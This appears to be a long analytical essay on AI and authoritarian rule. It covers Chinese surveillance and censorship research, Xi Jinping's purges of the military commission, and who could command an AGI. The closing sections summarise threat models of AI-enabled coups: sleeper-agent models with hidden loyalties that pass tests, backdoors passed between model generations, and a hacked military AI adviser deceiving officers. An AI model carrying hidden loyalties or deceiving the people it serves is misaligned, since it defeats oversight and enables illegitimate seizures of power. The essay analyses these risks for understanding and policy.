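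About 40 prefectures had finished the first phase by 2005. Their counties then raised spending on police, prosecutors and courts by 4% to 12% more than other counties did. Welfare spending still rose in these counties, but by about 31 million yuan less per county than elsewhere, while security spending rose by about 29 million yuan more. Xu argues that a tight budget cannot explain the smaller rise in welfare spending, because the combined shortfall in welfare, education and farm spending was about 60% larger than the extra spending on security.

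The second phase added street cameras, which 660 pilot counties received in three waves. Recorded political detentions in those counties almost doubled, from an average of 0.13 per county per year. The numbers are small because the database contains only cases that human rights groups and others documented, 4,531 over 12 years. By 2017 the gap between pilot counties and the rest had closed. Xu could not tell whether the police had already arrested most dissidents or whether people had learned to hide.

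In selectorate theory, a ruler spends on public goods because he needs many supporters. Xu's results suggest that he may also spend on them because he doesn't know who his enemies are. An AGI that identified his enemies could therefore lead him to cut this spending, which would hurt people who never opposed him, even if he still needed as many supporters.

Xu also suggests that digital surveillance makes dictators less reliant on soldiers and paramilitaries, and so less likely to lose power to them. He presents this as a subject for future research, and his spending figures don't clearly support it. The central government paid for most of the Golden Shield, so the extra local money went on the ordinary work of police, prosecutors and courts. Better information seems to have given them more to do in the years after 2005. Later purchases of facial recognition were associated with lower police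 recruitment, but neither study follows the same police forces through both periods.

### Censorship and the speech it removes

Censors have automated more of their work since then. Nathan Law wrote for the Carnegie Endowment in 2026 that platforms such as WeChat, Weibo and Douyin adopted AI tools because people could no longer review everything that more than a billion internet users posted. *AI-tocracy* (Cao, Li and Yue, 2025), which has the same title as the facial-recognition study, analyses a censorship system that a leading Chinese internet company sells.

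Eddie Yang, a political scientist at Purdue University, argues that repression makes AI censorship less accurate. A censorship model learns from examples of forbidden speech. The more a government punishes that speech, the fewer examples people provide. In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, Yang reports that the accuracy of AI censorship in China fell as repression increased, and fell most during political crises, when accuracy matters most to the government.

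Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*, describes a test in which Yang scored ten million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network like Twitter, using a political sensitivity model from an unnamed Chinese social media company. Training on more censored posts barely improved the results. Adding posts by Chinese speakers on Twitter improved them significantly, because people there wrote things that Weibo users avoided. Censors in China can therefore benefit from free speech abroad. Law thinks foreign posts help only partly, since people on Weibo and WeChat use coded language that may not appear on Twitter.

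More capable AI would probably remove much of this problem. A large language model is trained on a wide range of text, much of it uncensored, so it would already have the kind of information that Yang had to add from Twitter. It can also often work out what a new code word means from its context. In November 2022, Chinese protesters held up blank sheets of paper, which had no words for a keyword filter to detect. Any police officer who saw them knew what they meant, and a model that could interpret the whole scene might well work it out too.

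Finding out what silent people think is harder. An AGI could guess from their purchases, movements and private messages, but its guesses would be less reliable if people knew about this and changed their habits. A ruler may be able to tolerate this uncertainty. *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2026) presents a formal model in which heavy repression hides the dictator's popularity from his opponents as well as from him. If his opponents can't tell how many people would join them, they may not dare to act against him.

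### False alarms and missed threats

Jason Anastasopoulos and Jie Lian argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026) that AI, however good it becomes, cannot reliably pick out future dissidents from a whole population, because they are so rare. Any system that predicts who is dangerous needs a threshold, and lowering it to miss fewer real opponents means the police harass more innocent people. In the paper's example, a system that is 99% accurate scans a million people, of whom ten are real threats. It catches most of the ten but also flags thousands of innocent people.

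The table shows how much the choice of threshold matters. It assumes that the system gives everyone a suspicion score, and that the scores of innocent people and of real threats each follow a bell curve. It starts with a threshold that classifies 99% of both groups correctly, then raises it.

| Innocent people flagged | Number flagged in a million | Threats caught, out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 9.9 |
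| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.4 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 8.2 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 6.5 |

As Anastasopoulos and Lian say, the police can't have a list that is both short and complete. But under these assumptions they could reduce the false alarms from 10,000 to 100 and still catch about eight of the ten real threats. In a country of 1.4 billion people, the same error rates would mean flagging about 140,000 innocent people and missing about 2,500 real threats. A government that watched the people on the list without arresting them might consider this a good result.

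Police can also investigate the people a system flags. Suppose a second check is also 99% accurate and uses different information. About 100 of the 10,000 innocent people flagged at first would remain, along with 9.8 of the ten threats. Anastasopoulos and Lian point out that when humans do the checking, alerts pile up faster than analysts can read them. An AGI could read a suspect's messages and travel records itself, which would remove much of that bottleneck. The rarity of real threats is therefore a much weaker argument against a system that can investigate the people it flags with little human labor than against one that relies on a single scan.

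A second check helps only if its mistakes differ from those of the first. A man who visits a dissident cousin every week may look suspicious in his phone records, his travel and his messages, all for the same innocent reason. Some people also have no fixed intention for the police to discover, because they don't know whether they would join a protest until one passes their door.

Anastasopoulos and Lian give two further reasons why better AI would not solve the problem. People change their behaviour to avoid whatever the system looks for, so past data become a poor guide. Local officials also distort the figures, and may suppress alerts when leaders demand stability or exaggerate threats when leaders demand vigilance. A more capable system would adapt faster to evasion, but officials would still distort the figures for as long as they supplied the data or controlled what their superiors saw.

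Anastasopoulos and Lian's main example is the health code, a phone app that classed people as green, yellow or red during the Covid pandemic. It quarantined some people by mistake, without a clear explanation or a workable appeal. After three years of strict controls, protests broke out in several cities in November 2022, and on 7 December the government abruptly relaxed most of the rules. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this pattern of tightening and loosening "threshold whiplash". But people were protesting against lockdowns, which the government could have imposed without an app, and the economic cost was also pushing it to reopen. The episode is better evidence that arbitrary controls make people angry than that a system for predicting dissent would fail.

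They are more confident about AI that identifies people the police already have on file, which is a much easier task. The systems in *AI-tocracy* could do this by recognising faces in a crowd, so their success doesn't contradict the argument about prediction.

### Officers who don't act

Lian (2026) argues in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that "seeing is not enforcing". Autocrats still rely on coercion, and the people who carry it out can shirk, defect or disobey. In 2023, for example, most of Russia's security forces saw Wagner's column coming and stood aside.

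Lian also expects the costs to autocrats to rise in unexpected ways, and a simple example suggests how this might happen. If the police learn of half of all planned protests and officers act on what they learn 60% of the time, they stop 30% of the protests. If AI lets them learn of 95%, they stop 57%, but even perfect surveillance could not take them above 60%. Raising the rate at which officers act from 60% to 70% would stop another 5% of all planned protests without AI and another 9.5% with it, so officers who understood this could demand more for their loyalty.

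AI could also make the officers more reliable. Feldstein's *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Repression* lists three main advantages of AI for autocrats, one of which is help with "principal-agent loyalty problems", where subordinates pursue their own interests instead of the ruler's. This is convincing for everyday shirking. An officer's phone location would show whether he went to the address in the alert, and a system that checked his reports might detect that he had copied last week's.

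It is less convincing when many people refuse orders together. A ruler who learns that a whole garrison is waiting to see who wins still needs other people to punish the garrison, and they may be waiting too.

AI might also make orders easier to obey. According to *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), AI systems can obscure who is accountable for a decision. An officer who arrests a man because the system flagged him can blame the system if the arrest was a mistake. If Russian officers had received an automatic order under Putin's authority in 2023, they would have had less reason to fear misjudging his wishes.

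A government that replaces a large network of informers with automated surveillance may also face less hostility. Xu (2023), in *The Unintrusive Nature of Digital Surveillance and Its Social Consequences*, gave college students in two regions of China different information about how surveillance worked. Digital surveillance was less likely than surveillance by people to damage their trust in each other. Xu's explanation is that digital surveillance does not require anyone to intrude on their private lives. Older people may react differently from students.

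Neither *AI-tocracy* nor the Golden Shield study counts how often Chinese officers ignored alerts, but both measure outcomes that already reflect any shirking. Detentions still rose in the counties with cameras, and the weather had less effect on unrest where police had bought AI, so enough officers evidently did their jobs on ordinary days to produce these effects. Neither study covers a day when officers had to choose sides or fire on a large crowd, which is when Lian's warning matters most.

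After protests began in Iran in 2022, the government installed AI cameras to detect women who broke the rules on covering their hair, but many women kept breaking them. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the cameras also failed to prevent a nationwide uprising in January 2026, which the regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign Shia militias. They say that more than 30,000 people may have died. The regime may have used foreign militias because it doubted its own forces, although many Iranians also obeyed orders.

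Of the three obstacles, poor training data is the one that better AI would do most to remove. Better AI could also greatly reduce false alarms. Disobedience would remain a problem as long as people made the arrests, but armed machines might take over that job.

### Local officials and the centre

Besides disobeying, officials can frustrate the people above them by using a surveillance system for their own purposes. In 2022, customers of several rural banks in Henan province could not withdraw their savings and planned to protest. Local officials reportedly turned the customers' health codes red to stop them from travelling. The city of Zhengzhou later punished five officials for it.

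The central government had promoted the health codes to contain a disease, but it did not control every use of them. The police systems have a similar weakness. Beraja and colleagues studied prefecture-level contracts, under which local police chose the supplier and held the system. A police chief could therefore use the system against people who complained about the chief, as well as against protesters.

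| | Police surveillance | Health codes |
|---|---|---|
| Who could order its use? | Local police chiefs and party leaders, within national rules | Local officials, who could also misuse it |
| Who had to carry the order out? | Officers who read the alerts and made the arrests | Station staff, guards and neighbourhood workers |
| Who could refuse? | Officers, by ignoring an alert | The same people, by letting someone through |
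| Who could remove the person giving the order? | Higher party officials | Higher party officials, as in Zhengzhou |

Above these officials, the party leadership under Xi Jinping commands the security services and has been trying to learn more about the systems below it. Since March 2022, large platforms have had to register the recommendation algorithms that can influence public opinion. Later rules on generative AI require human review of politically sensitive functions, according to Anastasopoulos and Lian. Chinese regulators evidently want people to check what the AI does, which adds to the number of people the leadership depends on.

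A single AGI run from Beijing could read camera feeds and messages without waiting for local reports. Local officials would find it harder to hide a protest or to turn a rival's health code red. Beijing would still need them to act on what it learned, and they would know that it was watching them too. Officials whose income depends on hiding things from Beijing would have good reason to delay connecting their cameras.

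### Evidence from one country

*AI-tocracy* and Xu's study of the Golden Shield compare places within China, which all have the same ruling party. This helps isolate the effect of the technology, but it also means the results can't show whether a strongman or a junta would gain more from it than a party does.

Xu thinks his argument applies to most stable dictatorships that don't live off oil or similar income, and he notes that juntas are less stable and have become rare. His one detailed example outside China is Venezuela, where in 2004 Hugo Chávez's government obtained the names of several million voters who had tried to remove him from office and distributed the list to officials in a simple computer program. Afterwards, the earnings of the people listed fell by 5% and their employment rate fell by 1.3 percentage points. Chávez did this without AI, but he needed officials throughout the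 state who were willing to punish people on the list.

Russia and Iran differ from China in wealth, technology and the scale of the unrest as well as in regime type, so a simple comparison would mislead. Researchers have found that dictatorships that rely more on digital repression tend to last longer, but they could not establish that the repression was the cause. None of the studies described here tests whether AI policing works differently when nobody around the ruler can constrain him.

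The data cover years in which Xi Jinping was gathering power, but the results of *AI-tocracy* and the Golden Shield study leave out any effect this had on all of China's police alike. Both studies remove anything that changed across the whole country at the same time, so that national trends don't distort the comparison between places. Deng, Demes and Chen, in *Xi Jinping's Surveillance State*, describe how surveillance intensified between 2012 and 2020 and merged with grassroots organisations, which suggests that Xi's government was adding neighbourhood workers along with the cameras.

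## China's party leadership under Xi Jinping

The same party governed China in 2005 and 2026, so comparing the two years shows roughly what changed as power shifted to Xi Jinping. Not every difference is due to him, because China also became much richer over those two decades.

### Collective leadership after Mao

Mao Zedong led the Chinese Communist Party until his death in September 1976. A month later his successor, Hua Guofeng, had Mao's widow and three of her allies arrested. To do this, he needed the support of Marshal Ye Jianying, a vice-chairman of the military commission, and Wang Dongxing, who commanded the leaders' guards. Deng Xiaoping, who soon displaced Hua, had twice lost his posts under Mao. In an August 1980 speech, Deng blamed the party's worst mistakes partly on the concentration of power in one man and on officials who held their posts for life.

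The party then adopted rules and customs on term limits, retirement and succession. The 1982 constitution limited the president to two consecutive five-year terms. No written limit applied to the general secretary, who leads the party, or to the chairman of the Central Military Commission (CMC), which commands the armed forces. From 2002, by custom, Politburo members retired if they were 68 or older when a party congress met, and could stay if they were 67. The party also brought future leaders into the Politburo Standing Committee, its highest body, years before they took over. Hu Jintao joined it in 1992 and became general secretary ten years later.

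In 2005 the Standing Committee had nine members, and each ran his own field. Wen Jiabao ran the government, and Luo Gan ran the police and courts. Hu Jintao chaired the meetings but could not easily overrule a colleague in that colleague's field.

Andrew Nathan, a political scientist at Columbia University, argued in *Authoritarian Resilience* (2003) that arrangements like these had helped the party survive. The arrangements never bound everyone, however. Deng chaired the CMC but did not formally lead the party when he helped bring down two general secretaries, in 1987 and 1989. Jiang Zemin, Hu's predecessor, kept the chairmanship of the CMC until September 2004, and the generals who ran it under Hu owed their rise to Jiang. In *Rethinking Chinese Politics* (2021), Joseph Fewsmith argues that the rules were always weaker than they looked and that leaders depended on putting their own people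 in key posts. This is close to Torigian's view of how leaders won power after Stalin and Mao.

If Fewsmith is right, the limits on Hu Jintao in 2005 came mostly from other leaders' networks, and a successor who broke up those networks would face few limits.

### How Xi dismantled it

Xi became general secretary and chairman of the Central Military Commission on the same day in November 2012. The Politburo Standing Committee shrank to seven members, and the head of the security services no longer had a seat. Within about two years, Xi was chairing new party bodies on economic reform, national security and the internet.

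Xi's anti-corruption campaign also removed other leaders' networks. Zhou Yongkang, who had overseen the security services as a member of the previous Standing Committee, was sentenced to life in prison in 2015, although an unwritten understanding had protected retired members of that committee. Investigators also brought down Guo Boxiong and Xu Caihou, the two generals most closely associated with Jiang.

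In 2016 the party gave Xi the title of "core" leader. In March 2018 the legislature abolished the limit on presidential terms by 2,958 votes to two, with three abstentions. At the 2022 congress Xi, who was 69, took a third term as general secretary. The premier, Li Keqiang, left the leadership at 67, young enough to stay under the old retirement custom, while General Zhang Youxia stayed at 72. No obvious successor joined the Standing Committee.

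### Svolik's model

In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), Yale political scientist Milan Svolik tries to explain why some dictators escape their colleagues' control and most do not. Of the 303 dictators in his study who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, insiders removed 205, about two-thirds, in coups.

In Svolik's model, a dictator shares power with allies and can try to take more than his share. The allies can rebel in response, which is dangerous for both sides. The dictator acts partly in secret, so they see only ambiguous signs of what he is doing. If they do nothing, he becomes stronger and their next rebellion is less likely to succeed. Svolik calls a regime a contested autocracy while the allies can still credibly threaten the leader, and an established autocracy once they cannot. The few leaders who become established can expect to rule until they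 die or something outside the ruling group removes them. The model implies that coups become less likely the longer a dictator has been in office, and Svolik's data support this.

An invented example shows why there is a point of no return. Suppose that a place in a shared leadership is worth 8 to an ally, and the same place under a leader whom nobody can check is worth 3. A successful rebellion restores shared leadership, and a failed one costs the ally 10. Let s be the chance that a rebellion succeeds and g the probability, in the allies' view, that the leader really is grabbing power. They rebel if

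$$8s - 10(1-s) > 3g + 8(1-g)$$

which simplifies to g > 3.6(1 − s).

| Chance that a rebellion succeeds | How sure the allies must be before they act |
|---|---|
| 95% | 18% |
| 85% | 54% |
| 75% | 90% |
| 65% | Even certainty is not enough |

Suppose the allies' chance of ousting the leader starts at 85% and falls by ten points each time he removes a rival. If they are only half sure what the first removal means, they let it pass. After the second, they have to be 90% sure to act. After the third, their chance of success is too low to justify acting, even if they know exactly what he is doing.

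Svolik argues that formal institutions help a leader's allies mainly by making it easier for them to see what he is doing. They can see when he stays in office past a fixed date, and a committee that meets regularly notices when he starts making decisions outside it. But the rules last only as long as the allies are strong enough to enforce them.

The removal of Guo Boxiong and Xu Caihou was an ambiguous sign that Xi was concentrating power, because both men were by most accounts very corrupt and many officials wanted the army cleaned up. Abolishing the presidential term limit in 2018 was an unmistakable sign, but by then Xi had already replaced many commanders and much of the party leadership. Nobody knows whether he planned the order of these moves.

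Svolik's model also assumes that the allies lose when the leader gains. In 2012 some of them may have wanted a stronger leader, since corruption and a scandal involving Bo Xilai, an ambitious provincial chief, had frightened the party. Alice Miller argued in *How Strong Is Xi Jinping?* (2014) that Xi's new roles were still compatible with collective leadership. If his colleagues gave him power to deal with a crisis, they failed to take it back afterwards, as the model would predict.

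### The purge of the Central Military Commission

The commission appointed in 2022 consisted of Xi and six officers, five of whom have since gone. The table draws on a chronology in The Rio Times' *China’s Military Purge Explained for US Readers* (2026).

| Officer | Main post | What the party did |
|---|---|---|
| Li Shangfu | Defence minister from March 2023 | Expelled him in June 2024 |
| Miao Hua | Head of political work, including senior appointments | Suspended him in November 2024 and expelled him in October 2025 |
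| He Weidong | Vice-chairman | Expelled him in October 2025 |
| Zhang Youxia | Senior vice-chairman | Put him under investigation in January 2026 and later expelled him |
| Liu Zhenli | Chief of the joint staff | Treated him in the same way as Zhang Youxia |
| Zhang Shengmin | Head of military discipline | Made him vice-chairman in October 2025 and a Politburo member a year later |

In May 2026 a military court sentenced Li and an earlier defence minister, Wei Fenghe, to death with a two-year reprieve, according to the Russian magazine Эксперт's *В Китае бывшего чиновника приговорили к смертной казни за взятки*.

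The official charges against Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli are both political and financial. Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026) reports that investigators found they had formed "self-serving cliques", been disloyal to the party and taken bribes in return for promotions. The army's newspaper also accused them of damaging Xi's authority. The two kinds of charge overlap because an officer who sells promotions gains subordinates who owe him their careers. A purge of corrupt generals can therefore also remove generals who have their own following.

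On 29 October 2026 the Central Committee, the body of senior officials that formally chooses the party's leaders, confirmed the expulsion of 33 of its members and alternates. The Tribune's *Displeased by spotty obedience, Xi continues culling party leaders* (2026) calls this a record since Mao. Of the 44 uniformed officers who became full members in 2022, only Zhang Shengmin and Dong Jun, the defence minister, still have their seats. Of the original 376 members and alternates, 279 attended. ABC Color's *China eleva al Politburó al único militar que permanece junto a Xi* (2026) notes that the 97 absences are not a count of purged officials, since people can be absent for other reasons.

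Xi also removed his own associates. A Japanese-language commentary, HeadTopics' *中共軍トップ5人が粛清、指導体制麻痺で空席が相次ぐ*, lists Zhong Shaojun among the expelled. Zhong had been an aide to Xi since the 2000s and had run the CMC's general office. Zhang Youxia was also widely regarded as Xi's ally.

Zhang Shengmin is now the only other member of the CMC. He spent most of his career as a political officer and then as an investigator, and has little experience of commanding troops, according to Soha's *Một vị tướng Trung Quốc bất ngờ thăng tiến chưa từng thấy* (2026). Xi still promotes officers, and raised two to general in July, but neither those promotions nor the plenum filled the five empty seats. HeadTopics reports that deputies are running both the joint staff and the political work department, whose last permanent head lost his post two years ago.

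After the plenum, the military issued new rules for assessing and promoting officers. According to RTP's *China revê critérios de promoção militar para reforçar lealdade política*, the army's newspaper admitted that political loyalty was still "difficult" to judge, especially in "two-faced" officers, and blamed vague criteria, infrequent checks and limited means of assessment. It called for assessing officers' behavior in private as well as on duty. A system that could read officers' messages and follow their movements would be an obvious way to do this, so Xi may want an AGI as much for watching his generals as for watching the public.

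### Is China now a personalist regime?

Geddes's test for a personalist regime is whether the party can act independently of its leader. Susan Shirk, a political scientist and former American diplomat, argued in a 2018 essay subtitled *The Return to Personalistic Rule* that China was becoming personalist again. The evidence is stronger now that Xi has a third term, no visible successor and a military commission with only one other member. After the October 2025 plenum, Chatham House's *China’s leaders’ meeting confirms Xi’s authority* (2025) described his authority as unchallenged.

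One argument that the party still constrains Xi is that it follows its own procedures. The CMC investigated Zhang Youxia, the Politburo approved his expulsion in September 2026 and the Central Committee confirmed it in October, as the party's rules require. The party also decides the careers of officials across the country, as Geddes expects of a single-party regime. It has more than 100 million members, and Xi cannot supervise them all. In a January speech that the party journal *Qiushi* published in October, he complained that some directives "are not applied or are applied incorrectly", ABC Color reports.

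Neither point shows that anyone can stop Xi. The Soviet Central Committee also met to approve Beria's fall, a week after officers had seized him. In Zhang Youxia's case the gap was nine months. Officials who quietly ignore directives can frustrate a leader, as Saddam Hussein's officials did, but they have no say in what he decides. Geddes's question is whether senior colleagues can refuse or remove the leader, and nobody has seen Xi's colleagues do either in recent years.

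The resolution that the Central Committee adopted in October 2026 is harder to interpret. HeadTopics reports that the resolution stresses "collective leadership" and "inner-party democracy", phrases that had fallen out of use, and warns that no individual may place himself above the organisation. It suggests that these passages may weaken the heads of departments and provinces, who might resent losing their privileges. It also mentions the view that Xi wanted to appear respectful of the party's internal democracy, perhaps as a concession in return for being allowed to stay for life.

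The resolution's limits on Xi's subordinates are weak evidence of limits on Xi himself, because he wrote them and they are described as a way of strengthening central control. If he had conceded them to colleagues, that would be evidence that he still needs those colleagues. But according to Global Times' *Xi plays decisive role in drafting CPC leadership's resolution* (2026), he headed the drafting group and set its overall vision. In the official English text, Beijing Review's *Resolution of the Central Committee of the Communist Party of China* (2026), the committee also claims to have strengthened "the centralized, unified leadership of the Central Committee", with Xi at its core.

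The purges could be a sign of either strength or weakness. In Svolik's terms, Xi may be an established autocrat, who can dismiss his top general because nobody can resist, or a contested one, who might do so because he has found a threat. HeadTopics leans towards the second reading, noting that Xi had not inspected an army unit in 2026 and that, unlike Mao and Deng, he has not quickly replaced the commanders he purged. An outsider cannot rule out a failed plot, but no unit is known to have moved to protect Zhang Youxia, and his dismissal left the army with no senior figure of comparable standing. However secure Xi was in January, he was probably harder to remove by October.

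On the available evidence, China is closer to one-man rule than to the party regime it had in 2005, especially in control of the army. But it has a working bureaucracy, unlike Libya under Gaddafi, who dismantled most state institutions. The party could probably govern without Xi, and when he dies or becomes too ill to rule, it could recover some of its power over the leader.

### What to look for before the 2027 congress

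The party will hold its next congress in the second half of 2027. Observers widely expect Xi, who is 73, to get a fourth term, according to ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026). A fourth term would not settle the argument, since colleagues with real influence might also prefer him to a fight over the succession. Other decisions would be more informative. The table shows what to expect under each view.

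| Decision | If the party still constrains Xi | If he has escaped its control |
|---|---|---|
| Succession | A younger civilian becomes a vice-chairman of the CMC, as Hu did in 1999 and Xi in 2010 | No civilian gets that post |
| Retirement | The age limit applies to his allies as well | Allies stay on as exceptions, while others leave early |
| Empty military seats | Officers with different patrons fill them | They stay empty, or go to officers who depend on Xi |
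| Party titles | They stay as they are | Xi revives the title of party chairman |

Zhang Shengmin is worth watching because he is 68 and would have to step down under the old retirement custom. His promotion to the Politburo was the first outside a party congress since 1994, according to Mint's *Who is Zhang Shengmin?*.

The October meeting expelled 24 full members of the Central Committee but promoted only ten alternates to replace them, leaving seats empty. Neil Thomas of the Asia Society, a research organisation, wondered whether too many of the other alternates had political problems. If so, the purge has also reached the people who were supposed to replace its victims.

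There may be little new evidence before the congress. According to HeadTopics, the Central Committee usually holds its last meeting just before a congress, so unless it holds an extra one, the CMC may still have only two members on 1 August 2027, the hundredth anniversary of the army's founding. A delay would fit either view, because Xi might be unable to agree on names with his colleagues or might trust none of the candidates.

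### Who could command a Chinese AGI

No public document specifies who would control an AGI in China. The party bodies that already supervise research, security and the army are the most likely candidates, and Xi chairs most of them.

The Central Science and Technology Commission, which the party created in 2023, directs national research policy. Its head is Ding Xuexiang, a member of the Standing Committee who used to run Xi's office. In 2005 the corresponding group belonged to the government, and the premier led it. A national AGI programme would probably come under Ding's commission while it was still a research project.

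Once the system could be used for surveillance or cyberattacks, other bodies would have a claim to it. Xi chairs the Central National Security Commission, which coordinates policy on threats at home and abroad, and the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, whose office regulates generative AI. The Central Political and Legal Affairs Commission supervises the police and courts. The army would answer to the Central Military Commission, where Xi has the final say as chairman. Each of these bodies might want its own copy, as Argentina's three armed services probably would have. Argentina's junta had no superior, but Xi could decide which bodies got a copy and what each copy was allowed to do.

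Xi would be the only person heading the security, internet and military bodies at the same time. Colleagues in charge of one field might not know what the AGI was doing in another. In Svolik's model, allies can resist a power grab only if they notice it. The removal of the presidential term limit in 2018 was public, but a change in who could give orders to an AGI, or read its records, might be known only to a few engineers and the official who asked for it.

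The labs would have little formal power to refuse. Most of China's leading models come from private companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance, but a 2017 law requires organisations to support intelligence work. In an interview with Truex, *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, the Stanford professor Jennifer Pan explains that the government decides what AI models may not say and leaves the companies to enforce the rules. Models stopped answering questions about censored people and events after the government required this. Companies that obey on censorship would probably obey on more important matters too, though engineers could still delay or hide how the system worked. The state would depend on these engineers until it had its own copy of the system and people able to run it.

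### New allies from the AI industry

AI could also affect Xi's position by creating wealthy people who owe their success to him. José Kaire, a political scientist at Arizona State University, suggests this in *Strong economies, strongman leaders* (2026), which extends his book *The Road to Repression*, about dictators who open up their economies. New business leaders can threaten established insiders, such as party officials and officers. If the insiders are strong enough to stage a coup, the leader may reassure them by repressing the newcomers' potential allies in the opposition. Kaire argues that Mexico's presidents did this to compensate their party for economic reforms. If the insiders are weak, the leader does not need to appease them.

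According to Kaire, the Chinese state promotes AI firms that follow Xi's priorities and disciplines more independent entrepreneurs. The people who run the favoured firms could become "an alternative base of support", which would give Xi more freedom in dealing with established elites. Kaire adds that nobody yet knows the extent of this.

Under selectorate theory, entrepreneurs would fall outside Xi's winning coalition, because he does not obviously need their support to stay in power. They command no troops and have little say in choosing the party's leaders. The government showed how easily it could deal with them in November 2020, when it stopped the stock-market listing of Jack Ma's financial company, Ant Group, after he had criticised regulators.

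An AGI could change this by making Xi depend on its builders for work that generals, police chiefs and officials do now. The builders would have less reason than those officials to want his job. They could be better allies than generals, but only until the state had staff who could run the system without them. After that, they would be as easy to replace as Ma was.

The recent purge is loosely consistent with Kaire's idea. HeadTopics reports that eight of the 18 civilians the Central Committee punished in October came from state-owned arms manufacturers. These companies are part of the old military elite, and their leaders lost their places while private AI firms were growing. But corruption in arms purchases would explain the same pattern without any plan to replace one elite with another.

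### The four questions in 2005 and 2026

The table gives the answers for a nationwide instrument of the state, such as the police or the army. The same people would probably have had the same powers over an AGI, if one had existed.

| | 2005, under Hu Jintao | 2026, under Xi Jinping |
|---|---|---|
| Who could order its use? | The Standing Committee, with each member leading in his own field | Xi, through bodies that he or his allies lead |
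| Who had to carry the order out? | Ministries, provincial leaders and generals, many with patrons other than Hu | Officials and officers whom Xi has promoted or not yet removed, and private labs |
| Who could refuse? | Members of the Standing Committee, by withholding their agreement, and provinces, by delaying | Subordinates, by quietly not acting |
| Who could remove the person giving the order? | His colleagues, with the support of retired leaders such as Jiang | Formally the Central Committee, but in practice nobody obvious |

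The last row matters most for an AGI, because a leader who cannot be removed could keep control of the system for as long as it worked. In October 1976 it took a successor with a recognised claim, a marshal and the commander of the guards to arrest Mao's widow. In 2005 Jiang still had followers at the top of the army, so a similar group was at least imaginable. In 2026 the closest equivalent to the marshal would have been Zhang Youxia, a general with combat experience in Vietnam and decades of army contacts, but his case is now with military prosecutors.

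## How each kind of ruler could command an AGI

A general like Zhang Youxia can threaten a leader only if officers and soldiers would follow him. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that such AI could let someone seize power without followers. They assume systems that outperform the best human experts at planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design, along with robots that can replace soldiers. An AGI does only cognitive work, so a ruler who had one would still need armed people until machines could replace them.

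Their recommendations are for democracies, but they think AI could help someone seize power in an autocracy too. That person might be a plotter, or a ruler who wants to escape the control of his party or army.

### Loyal workforces, hidden loyalties and exclusive access

One danger is an AI workforce that openly puts one person's orders first. Soldiers and civil servants can change their minds about a leader, but engineers might train AI systems not to. Davidson and his co-authors don't expect this by default, because many people will insist that military and government systems follow the law. But a head of state often formally commands the armed forces, which gives him a respectable reason to demand obedience, and the threat of war could cut the debate short. In one of their scenarios, engineers train military robots to obey both the law and the head of state without settling which comes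 first, so the robots carry out some illegal orders.

A rule that AI must follow the law would restrain an autocrat less, because he can often change the law. Argentina's army changed the law in 1982 by publishing a new statute, and an AGI trained to follow the law might have accepted it the same day. In a party regime, it may be unclear which of two bodies is supreme. In 1957 the Soviet Presidium tried to remove Khrushchev, but the Central Committee overruled it. An AGI told to obey "the party" would have had to choose between them, and whoever wrote its instructions could have decided the struggle in advance by naming one of them.

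An AI system could also have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve the government while working for someone else. It might pass every test before acting. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that conceal their real goal until they can act on it. In 2025, Davidson and his co-authors thought a loyalty in a prominent system would be very hard to hide. They expect hiding one to become easier once AI does most of the work of building new AI, because the head of a project could then tell one generation of systems to insert the loyalty into the next.

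Someone with exclusive access to the most capable system could do without a loyal army by hacking into armed machines the state already has. He might not need many of them, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep the rest of the army from intervening. In another scenario, officers hack an AI adviser that the whole army uses, and it tells everyone at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. A ruler could use the same method to stay in power. Many Russian officers in June 2023 were probably waiting to see who would win, and an adviser they all trusted could have told them that Putin had won.

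The table shows who would be best placed to obtain each of these advantages.

| | One man | Party leadership | Junta |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI workforce openly loyal to one person | The ruler, by ordering it | The leader, if his colleagues let him set the training rules | A commander, within his own service |
| Hidden loyalty | The engineers, or the relative who supervises them | The project's head, or a security service with access to it | Officers and engineers in the service that runs the project |
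| Exclusive access | The ruler and whoever operates the system for him | The leader, or the colleague in charge of that field | The service that holds the machines |

Of the three kinds of ruler, a strongman could most easily get an AGI workforce that is openly loyal to him, but he would also be most at risk from a hidden loyalty to someone else. Nobody in his government is independent enough to check the engineers' work, and he may not understand it himself. If he downloaded or bought a foreign model, its developer could have hidden a loyalty in it. Davidson and his co-authors say that auditors looking for a hidden loyalty need the training data and ideally the training code, which developers who publish a model's weights usually don't release.

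### Security forces that can no longer refuse

A government could also become unaccountable without anyone plotting a coup. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions serve people partly because they need people's work, and that this pressure will weaken as machines take over the work. Security forces now restrain a government because they can overthrow it, or stand by while others do, if it treats them or their families too badly. They can also refuse particular orders, together or individually. This is true in autocracies too, since even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its police and army.

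AI that did the surveillance and fighting would weaken both restraints. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to adopt it mainly to keep up with rival states and cut administrative costs. They add that AI systems, if their owners can control them, don't take bribes or build power bases of their own. That would especially appeal to a dictator who worries about coups.

Losing subordinates who can obstruct orders would matter most under one-man rule. The people who frustrated Saddam Hussein were mostly below him, such as scientists who hid delays and militiamen who let villagers escape. He had no colleagues who could overrule him, so if machines had replaced those subordinates, nothing inside the state would have limited what he could do. A party leader whose police could no longer refuse orders would still have to deal with his colleagues, if they had power of their own.

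In a junta, officers can restrain their leader because each of them commands troops. Buying drones instead of recruiting soldiers would change this if headquarters controlled the drones, but not if the same officers did. An officer might not learn that headquarters controlled his drones until he tried to use them against his leader.

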